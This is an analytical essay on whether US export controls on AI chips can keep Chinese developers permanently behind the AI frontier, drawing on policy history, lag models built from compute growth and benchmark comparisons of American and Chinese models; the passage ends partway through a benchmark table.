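# Can denying a rival computing power keep it permanently one step behind the AI frontier?

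## What does it mean to deny a rival the lead rather than the technology?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies need a government licence to ship these chips, and the government's default is to refuse one for the best chips. Chinese companies have still built strong AI models, usually some months after American companies built models of similar ability. Critics say this shows the policy has failed. Some defenders answer that the controls can succeed without keeping strong AI out of China, as long as they keep China from building the strongest AI first.

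### Compute and the frontier

Compute is the computing power used for AI. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, counts as compute all the chips and infrastructure that a developer needs to train, run and improve AI systems. Each of these three uses draws on the same chips.

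To train a model, a developer passes enormous quantities of text, code and images through a network of numerical parameters, which the computer adjusts bit by bit until the network's outputs improve. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at about 25,000. It also reports expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030.

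Better methods take compute too, because researchers find them mostly by experiment. Before a large training run, a lab will train many small models, each with some change to the method. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company behind the Claude models, argues that more compute allows more experiments, and those lead to more improvements that get more out of each chip. Researchers call physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods "effective compute".

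Daily use of a model, called inference, also takes computing power. Every answer to a customer uses some, and a model that works alone on a programming task for hours uses a great deal. A company short of chips has to choose between using them to serve customers and using them to train next year's model.

Washington controls compute, rather than data or talent, because few firms supply it. China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people. But chips from three American companies (Nvidia, Google and Amazon) made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to figures the American Action Forum takes from Stanford's AI Index. Firms in the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking machines.

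The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. In practice the word usually refers to publicly released models, because outsiders can test only those. Companies do hold stronger models back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The leader is the side that reaches new capabilities first, here mostly American developers, and the follower is the side that reaches them later, here mostly Chinese developers. The lag is the number of months since the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference between their best models today, measured in points on a common scale. A six-month lag can mean a large capability gap when progress is fast, but it hardly matters when progress is slow.

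### The controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has changed them every year since 2022, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for Congress, documents the changes up to September 2025.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and for some of the machines that make them. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips fell under the rule, so the company designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower links between chips.
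- October 2023: BIS redrew its thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. Nvidia designed another chip to fit under the new line, the H20.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and further kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced its repeal in May and never enforced it.
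- Spring and summer 2025: the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, then approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the change in December, with a 25 percent fee for the government, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.
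- May 2026: guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.
- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to rented compute. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with significant volumes of computing power, and so does anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

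In practice, smugglers and foreign data centres have supplied Chinese developers with a good deal of compute that these rules were meant to withhold.

### Denial, parity and leadership

A government that restricts a technology may want denial, which means keeping a capability from its rival altogether. It may settle for preventing parity, so that the rival can have the capability, but only later or in a weaker form. Or it may want only to prevent leadership, so that the rival can catch up but never reaches a new capability first. Each goal is easier to reach than the one before it, and a policy can fail at denial while succeeding at the other two.

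Suppose the letters A to F stand for successive capabilities, each harder than the last, and the leader reaches a new one every six months:

```
Month       0    6    12   18   24   30
Leader      A    B    C    D    E    F
Follower    -    -    A    B    C    D
```

The policy failed to keep capability A from the follower, which got it in month 12. By month 30 the follower also has B, C and D, but it stays twelve months behind throughout and never has anything the leader lacks. If the follower instead sped up near the end and reached F in month 30, at the same time as the leader, the two would be level, but the follower would still never have led. It would take the lead only if it reached G before the leader did.

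A steady lag therefore denies the follower each letter only temporarily. The leader has each one to itself for twelve months, and has to use that time to get whatever benefit it hopes to gain from being ahead. The diagram also doesn't show what causes the lag, because the two lines would look the same without export controls if the follower had started later or had less money.

American policy documents mix these goals. The remote-access rule of November 2026 seems aimed at denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and it justifies this by listing capabilities that nobody would want a rival to have at any date, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. The January 2026 rule, which made H200 sales to China possible, is closer to preventing leadership. The Bureau says the rule's conditions are meant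 to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. One condition caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume that American customers receive, which guarantees America an advantage of at least two to one in that chip. The rule doesn't guarantee any overall ratio, because that also depends on the chips China smuggles, rents and makes.

CSIS argues in its paper that the controls, though they won't be a perfect embargo, should raise the price of competing until a mix of smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips is no longer enough. This would slow China at first, and would come close to denying it the technology if frontier models come to need millions of chips each.

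### The leadership argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for controls that prevent only leadership runs as follows:

1. New capabilities appear first where compute is greatest.
2. Export controls keep the rival's compute below the leader's.
3. A follower can copy what someone else has shown to be possible, but it cannot go first.
4. Going first is what matters.

The first three together imply that the rival will not lead. The last is needed to justify giving up chip sales, because without it the United States would gain nothing by leading.

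Anthropic writes that model capability has risen with compute for more than a decade and that most of the gains came simply from using more. Anthropic has an interest here, because it sells AI models and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but the general trend is not in serious dispute. However, the argument that limiting compute denies a rival the lead requires more than a general trend, because a single important exception would refute it. If a lab with a tenth of the chips reaches one important capability first, the follower has led, even if labs with more chips usually get there first. The relevant evidence is therefore cases in which a smaller lab got somewhere first, and estimates of how much of the lag between American and Chinese models comes from compute rather than money, experience or an earlier start.

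Whether the controls keep China's compute lower depends on what one counts. The compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, can differ widely depending on whether it compares countries, companies or training runs. CSIS argues that national totals mislead because China could have far fewer chips overall and still gather enough in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, just as a country can deter a larger nuclear power without having as many warheads. If that is right, a wide national gap proves little, and the more useful evidence is the size of the largest Chinese clusters, the volume of smuggled and rented chips, and the output of China's own chipmakers.

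Anyone who claims that a follower can copy but not go first has to explain both why it stays close and why it stays behind. Copying takes relatively few resources, partly because the follower already knows that an advance is possible and so avoids many dead ends. It can also read published research and study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Another method is distillation, which transfers part of a stronger model's ability at lower cost by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this to American models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. All these methods help a follower approach the leader's level but help much less in going beyond it.

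But a company that copies can also invent, which CSIS considers the real danger. It points to electric cars, where Chinese makers such as BYD took the lead without ever mastering the combustion engine. The useful things to track are the replication window, which is how long a follower takes to match a capability after its first public demonstration, and any cases in which Chinese developers demonstrated something first.

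Anthropic's best example of the value of going first is software security. Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and chain them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model earlier, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. For a capability like this, a lead of some months has value because the leader can use the time to make those fixes.

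A lead offers less protection in other cases. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the danger begins when the amateur can get the model, and it matters little which country built one first. Anthropic raises this concern in its paper because Chinese developers often release open-weight models, and users can strip the safeguards from them. Although Anthropic firmly supports the controls, it also concedes that a country that adopts slightly weaker AI faster, across its economy and its army, might gain more than it loses by being behind.

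The word "permanently" adds the assumption that the premises hold year after year. If China's chipmakers catch up in, say, 2032, the argument stops working then. Its defenders reply that the controls need only last until the lead can sustain itself, which they think could happen through AI that builds better AI.

### From the "sliding scale" to a two-year lead

The official starting point is a speech given on 16 September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology conference that US export controls had long followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He abandoned that approach, saying that for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

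Under a sliding scale, the government lets the rival buy better chips as the best ones improve, so the rival stays about the same distance behind. The idea that China may have strong AI so long as it remains a step behind is therefore closer to the policy that Sullivan abandoned than to the one he announced. The lead he wanted was also in chips, which make AI and several other things possible. He supported denial in the same speech, praising the sanctions on Russia for forcing its army to use chips from dishwashers and saying that controls could degrade an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time. The Trump administration has since moved part of the way back to the sliding scale. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which was Nvidia's second-best AI chip according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor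 Chips* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved the argument from chips to AI itself in a January 2025 essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the American frontier at lower cost, and many readers had concluded that the controls were useless. Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces his account of the "bipolar" world that would follow if China could get that many, in which both countries have such systems. Amodei did not think that balance would last because, he wrote, even with equal AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and use its industrial strength to pull ahead.

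Amodei wrote that if China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having such AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his argument that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He presented this as a possibility and said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last.

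Amodei's unipolar world requires more than keeping China from leading, because in it China lacks the decisive systems altogether for a while. In an interview from the same period, he told Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, that whether Chinese firms kept making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips they could get. How far they have lagged since then is a fair test of that prediction.

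In a paper from May 2026, Anthropic says it thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the gaps in the controls and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. It describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, China doesn't get the equivalent of that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, China still trails, but its models are "only a few months behind", which Anthropic calls neck-and-neck. Anthropic argues that a short lag puts pressure on companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, leaves democracies little time to set rules for the technology, and weakens their position in any talks with Beijing about safety.

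By that standard, the situation in May 2026 was already much closer to the bad version than to the good one, since the same paper put the American lead at "at least several months". Neither Sullivan nor Anthropic, then, has argued that a lead of any size is enough, and Amodei wanted in his essay to keep China out of the decisive systems for a time. The minimal version, that it is enough for China never to go first, looks more like a fallback for people who want to defend the controls even though the lag has turned out to be short, though it might still be correct.

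Sullivan himself has come to doubt that a follower will stay in its place behind the leader. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* after he left office, he described the old American assumption that China was running the same race "just a few steps behind" and said that events had not supported it. He says China now pursues a different kind of power, through production, scale and control over critical inputs.

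### The case for selling the chips

The best-known opponent of the controls has been Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years. He agrees that the United States should stay ahead but disagrees about how. He argues that if Chinese developers can buy American chips, they will build their software around those chips, their money will fund American research, and China's own chipmakers, especially Huawei, will struggle to find customers. If the controls cut off the supply, those customers will go to Huawei, which will then have the revenue and experience to catch up. On this view, the United States should protect its lead in hardware, and it is better off with a China that depends on American hardware than with one that has learned to do without it.

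Nvidia makes the chips and has a lot of money at stake, but people who do not sell chips also support the argument. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards their own goals and have clearly sped up Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

But China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the export controls. The Congressional Research Service dates China's plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, and notes that Chinese policy tends to close the market to foreign firms once domestic firms can supply it. Anthropic, whose interest in the matter is opposed to Nvidia's, cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing's conduct in 2025 is the hardest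 evidence for Huang to explain. When Washington allowed the H20 back into China, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about it, and in September they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government content to depend on American chips would be unlikely to do that. It may partly have been bargaining, since the Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing was using such complaints to press for better chips.

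Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is willing at some point to cut off the supply, and a buyer who expects that will prepare for it. China has had good reason to expect a cutoff since October 2022, when the controls began. The dependence argument might have been a good reason not to impose the controls, but it is a weaker reason to lift them now.

The case for selling chips to China has lost political support. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The remote-access rule came out four days after he resigned. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been "key drivers" of the case for selling to China, and that policy was now moving towards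 tighter controls (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

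## Why might a follower with less compute stay a steady distance behind?

A follower can keep improving without catching up. AI gets cheaper every year, so many others will before long be able to train a model that only the richest companies can train today. But as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, whatever makes AI cheaper for the follower usually makes it cheaper for the leader too, and the leader can use the savings to train something better.

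### Cheaper for everyone

In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training. The money buys *b* computing operations, and the operations produce a model with performance *p*:

```
b = f_h(i)                  money into compute
p = f_a(b)                  compute into performance
p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)    money into performance
```

The function f_h describes how much computation a dollar buys with given hardware, and f_a describes how good a model that computation produces with given methods. Chained together, they give f_c, which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. By performance they mean something directly measurable, such as the share of images a model classifies correctly. A capability, such as writing working code, appears once performance is high enough.

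Both functions improve over time. AI chips deliver about 49 percent more computation per dollar each year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Methods improve even faster. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, better chips and methods together cut the cost of training a model to recognise 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

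The access effect is the fall in the price of a given level of performance, which lets more developers reach it. The performance effect is the rise in what a given budget buys. Both follow from the same improvement in efficiency, but it is easy to notice only the first, because a cheap copy of last year's best model makes news. Pilz and colleagues adapted the two effects from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which examined whether AI that learns from less data would help small firms compete with large ones. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that better efficiency leaves the ranking of developers unchanged if they all have the same algorithms and keep their other assets.

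Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a "secondary actor" with a moderate budget, and an individual with a very small one. They also imagine a "Capability X" that any model acquires above a certain level of performance. Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the three budgets are 100, 10 and 1, efficiency rises tenfold in each period, and X takes 1,000 units of effective compute. Bold type marks when each actor gets X.

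| Period | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | **1,000** | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | **1,000** | 100 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | **1,000** |

In period 3, even the individual can build a model with X. By then the large investor has a hundred times the effective compute that X requires, and it has had the first chance at every capability in between. X has spread to everyone, but developers still reach each new capability in the same order and will continue to do so in later periods.

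The example makes several simplifications, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. It holds budgets constant and gives everyone the same methods. In reality, the largest investors have raised their spending fastest and leading companies have become more secretive about their methods, both of which widen the gap. The example also assumes that developers can use only models they trained themselves, but an open-weight release narrows the gap by giving everyone the capability at once. The leader also loses its advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, as it has in reading handwritten digits.

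Chip controls enter this model through f_h. They make a dollar buy less computation in China than in America, because Chinese developers have to use slower chips or pay more for good ones. A Chinese company with as much money as its American rival would still be the secondary actor.

### Turning the order of arrival into months

Pilz and colleagues don't calculate how long the follower has to wait, but the invented numbers above offer one way to calculate it. The secondary actor has a tenth of the large investor's budget and efficiency rises tenfold per period, so the secondary actor arrives exactly one period late. The general formula below extends that reasoning and is an illustration, not a published result.

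Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and the follower always has 1/R as much as the leader. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader had R times less than it has now. If the lag is L years, the leader must have grown by a factor R in L years:

```
G^L = R
L = ln R / ln G
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and G is the annual growth of physical compute multiplied by the annual growth in the efficiency of methods. This example uses R = 10, the disadvantage that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses to examine whether "compute-poor" companies can compete. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The standard estimate for methods, from 2024, is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. That makes G = 15, and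 the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, closer to estimates from a couple of years ago, G would be 12.6 and the lag 10.9 months.

If copying and distillation let the follower reach the same level with a third of the compute, the effective ratio falls from 10 to 3.3, and the lag falls to 5.3 months (5.7 with the lower growth rate). The factor of three is a rough figure for the "several-fold" saving that Epoch AI thinks plausible on patchy evidence. The saving shortens the lag only to the extent that the leader doesn't share it. If a trick makes both sides three times as efficient, the ratio stays at 10.

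The growth rate of physical compute is fairly well known, with a 90 percent interval from Epoch AI of fourfold to sixfold a year, but the rate at which methods improve is less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates for language models, image recognition and the price of running models, which are surprisingly close, at about 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a personal essay by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold once the later stages of training are counted, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho was the lead author of the study behind the threefold figure, so he knows the weaknesses of the estimate he is revising. The table shows what each rate would mean if compute grows fivefold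 a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | G | Lag at R = 10 | Lag after a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3× | 15 | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 10× | 50 | 7.1 months | 3.7 months |
| 50× | 250 | 5.0 months | 2.6 months |

The rates differ by a factor of 25, but the lags differ only by a factor of 2.4. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The formula is consistent with this record, but the match barely tests it, because reasonable inputs can produce almost any lag in that range.

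### Months rather than years

If R and G stay constant, so does the lag. The follower can improve as fast as the leader for decades without narrowing the gap. To catch up, it must grow faster than the leader, and to overtake, it must end up with more effective compute. This is the clearest reason to think that a follower could remain permanently behind, though nothing guarantees that R and G will stay constant.

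A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is only ten months behind, because the leader itself had that much ten months ago. The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so each further increase in R adds less to it. A hundredfold gap would give a lag of 20 months, only twice as long as a tenfold gap. At G = 15, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would take an advantage in effective compute of between 15-fold and 225-fold. If copying cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, the advantage in physical compute would have to be between 45-fold and 675-fold.

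In the model, a leader with only 10 percent more compute than its rival would be about 13 days ahead and would still always arrive first. In practice, a delayed release or one good idea would reverse the order, so a compute advantage can guarantee the lead only if it puts the leader too far ahead for ordinary luck to change the order.

The formula also shows that the lag can change even when the two sides' relative strength doesn't. If compute growth slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year for everyone, G falls from 15 to 7.5 and the lag rises from 10.2 months to 13.7. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, but the lag is longer because the leader took more time to make the same progress. Epoch AI gives one reason to expect some slowing: about a third of past growth came from longer training runs, which may soon stop getting longer.

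The gap would stay the same when measured in points. Researchers often measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for putting many tests on one scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compared models' ECI scores with their training compute and found that scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. A tenfold ratio is 2.3 such units, so it corresponds to a gap of about 15 points, whatever the value of G. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

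These figures allow a rough check on the formula. The frontier has been rising by 14 ECI points a year since the first models that reason at length before answering, so a gap of 15 points takes about 13 months to cross, which is not far from 10.2. If methods were improving tenfold a year, the frontier should be rising by about 25 points a year instead of 14. However, newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so the figure of 6.5 may include some gains that came from methods rather than compute. A lower figure would be consistent with the faster estimates of how quickly methods improve.

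### When the follower gets the methods late

The 10.2-month lag holds only if both sides always use equally good methods. Companies don't publish everything, and a follower that has to work out what the leader did will use somewhat older methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Suppose a follower is always seven months behind on methods in general. At G = 15, methods supply about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute (ln 3 / ln 15), so the delay adds about 40 percent of seven months, or 2.8 months. The total lag is then 13 months and still constant.

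Complete secrecy would put the follower much further behind, because it would have to discover every method itself, with fewer chips for experiments. Estimates of the return to AI research are very uncertain, but Ho reports values both above and below one, the value at which doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. At a return of one, a follower doing a tenth of the research would in the long run have methods a tenth as efficient. Combined with a tenth of the training compute, this makes R = 100 and the lag about 20 months. The lag is about ten months for a follower that gets the leader's methods at once, and about five months for one that also saves a factor of three by training on the leader's models. Leaks may therefore affect the lag as much as the follower's chip supply does.

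Information also moves from followers to leaders. American companies can read Chinese papers and study Chinese open-weight models, then add those inventions to their own. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the spread of ideas favours compute-poor companies enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a follower that understands a rival's method on the day of release needs perhaps three months to train a new model.

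### Research needs chips too

The formula uses a single compute ratio, but a company splits its compute between the final training run, which produces the model it releases, and the work that comes before it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 9.6 percent of the research and development (R&D) compute budget at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

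Two reasonable estimates of R can therefore be far apart, depending on whether they count all R&D compute or only final training runs. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about 35 times the $141 million that MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025. By the same estimates, OpenAI spent only about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs. The smaller ratio is what matters if MiniMax can learn the methods from others, but the larger one matters too if it has to find them by experiment.

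A follower that could skip most of the experiments should be able to put a larger share of its compute into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. Even MiniMax's share might be as low as 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but there is little sign so far that Chinese developers have avoided spending compute on research by relying on American work.

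A model's quality depends on more than compute. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest training run it knows of, but in Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor companies, Ho judges that model to be probably inefficient for its size. A company with fewer chips but better engineers or data could beat it. In the formula, such advantages lower the effective R, as distillation does. But American companies also have good engineers, and the money to attract more. The same essay puts salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

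### Methods that work better with more compute

So far we have assumed that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount, so that a technique that doubles the efficiency of a large training run also doubles that of a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important technique of the past decade.

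Earlier research had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of those years, changing one at a time, to measure how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things the researchers hadn't tested, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

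To find the rest, they trained models of different sizes and compared how quickly each design improved. The two designs were the LSTM, the usual kind of language model before 2017, and the Transformer, on which almost all current language models are based. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the lower of two quality levels, and 29 times less to reach the higher one. If that trend continues up to the amounts of compute used in 2023, switching to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

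Developers later changed how they divide compute between model size and training data, which also helped large runs more than small ones. In the researchers' reconstruction, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain was about 3,400-fold for a developer at the compute frontier, but perhaps only 20-fold for one at the very small scale of 10^16 operations.

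Some methods bring greater gains at larger scale, which favours the leader in two ways. The leader gets more out of the same published idea because it can apply it at a larger scale. It is also more likely to discover such ideas, because a laboratory with few chips might test a method as important as the Transformer, see a modest gain and drop it. Epoch AI notes that the modern Transformer-based language model, the laws relating compute to performance and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

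The lag is longer if measured gains in efficiency come from larger runs rather than new methods. In the extreme case, nobody has discovered anything for years, and all the gains come from applying old methods in ever larger runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then where the leader was when it had a tenth of its present compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that was 17 months ago rather than ten, because the follower gets no help from improving methods.

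The true figure probably lies between the two. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency at that scale rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, this would give a lag of about 13 months. But most of the efficiency gain came from better data. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, which would mean that some kinds of progress favour the follower.

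Gundlach and colleagues' evidence also has limits. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho points out that their projection to frontier budgets extends the trend across about five orders of magnitude. They didn't study anything invented after 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. Direct comparisons of more recent models suggest that smaller developers have benefited greatly from better methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier and does far better on a standard test of general knowledge. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. It estimates that the compute needed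 to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

That is close to the quantity in the lag formula, since a follower is trying to reach a level that someone else has already reached. With compute growing fivefold a year, MIRI's range gives a lag of between 4.8 and 6.3 months at R = 10. Some of the fall in required compute may come from training on stronger models' outputs, in which case subtracting a further saving for distillation would count it twice. The estimate also depends on few models, and Ho shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute and came out a month later, which taken literally means that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12 a year. Still, if the compute needed to match an old model has been falling even a few-fold a year, a follower has not had to wait the full 17 months.

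Cunningham and colleagues suggest that methods may have favoured scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing and concentrated on methods that pay off in large runs. If so, the bias reflects what researchers chose to look for, and a country cut off from chips would have good reason to look for methods that depend less on scale. Ho suspects that methods giving large gains without more compute are hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already. That is a reasonable guess about American laboratories, which could usually buy more chips instead, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese ones, which have had to search harder since 2022.

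## How far behind have Chinese models been?

By the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about five months to more than a year. Measurements of the real lag vary even more. For the best models of 2026, they range from six weeks to ten months, and testers can differ by half a year on the same model. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests they choose and how they convert scores into months.

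### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition maths problems or bugs in real programs, on which anyone can compare models. Each one covers only a few skills, and it stops telling good models apart once they all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI and the US government therefore combine many benchmarks, using a method from exam research called item response theory. If students sit different papers, a simple percentage is unfair to those who got the hard one. Item response theory estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, by looking for the values that best explain who answered what correctly. Here the students are AI models. In the simplest version,

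```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d - a))
```

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the task. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance at anything easier.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and finds when the best American model was last at that level, treating ECI scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American by this measure, and the lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

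A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops at once. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, so the lag was eight months. Measuring on the day of a big Chinese release gives a lower figure than the average over the year.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to fit one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and found the lines about eight months apart. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

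On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

### Two months or eight?

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them use tasks that developers can't download. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

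| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 79 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 90 |
| Three maths competitions | 96–100 | 96–97 |

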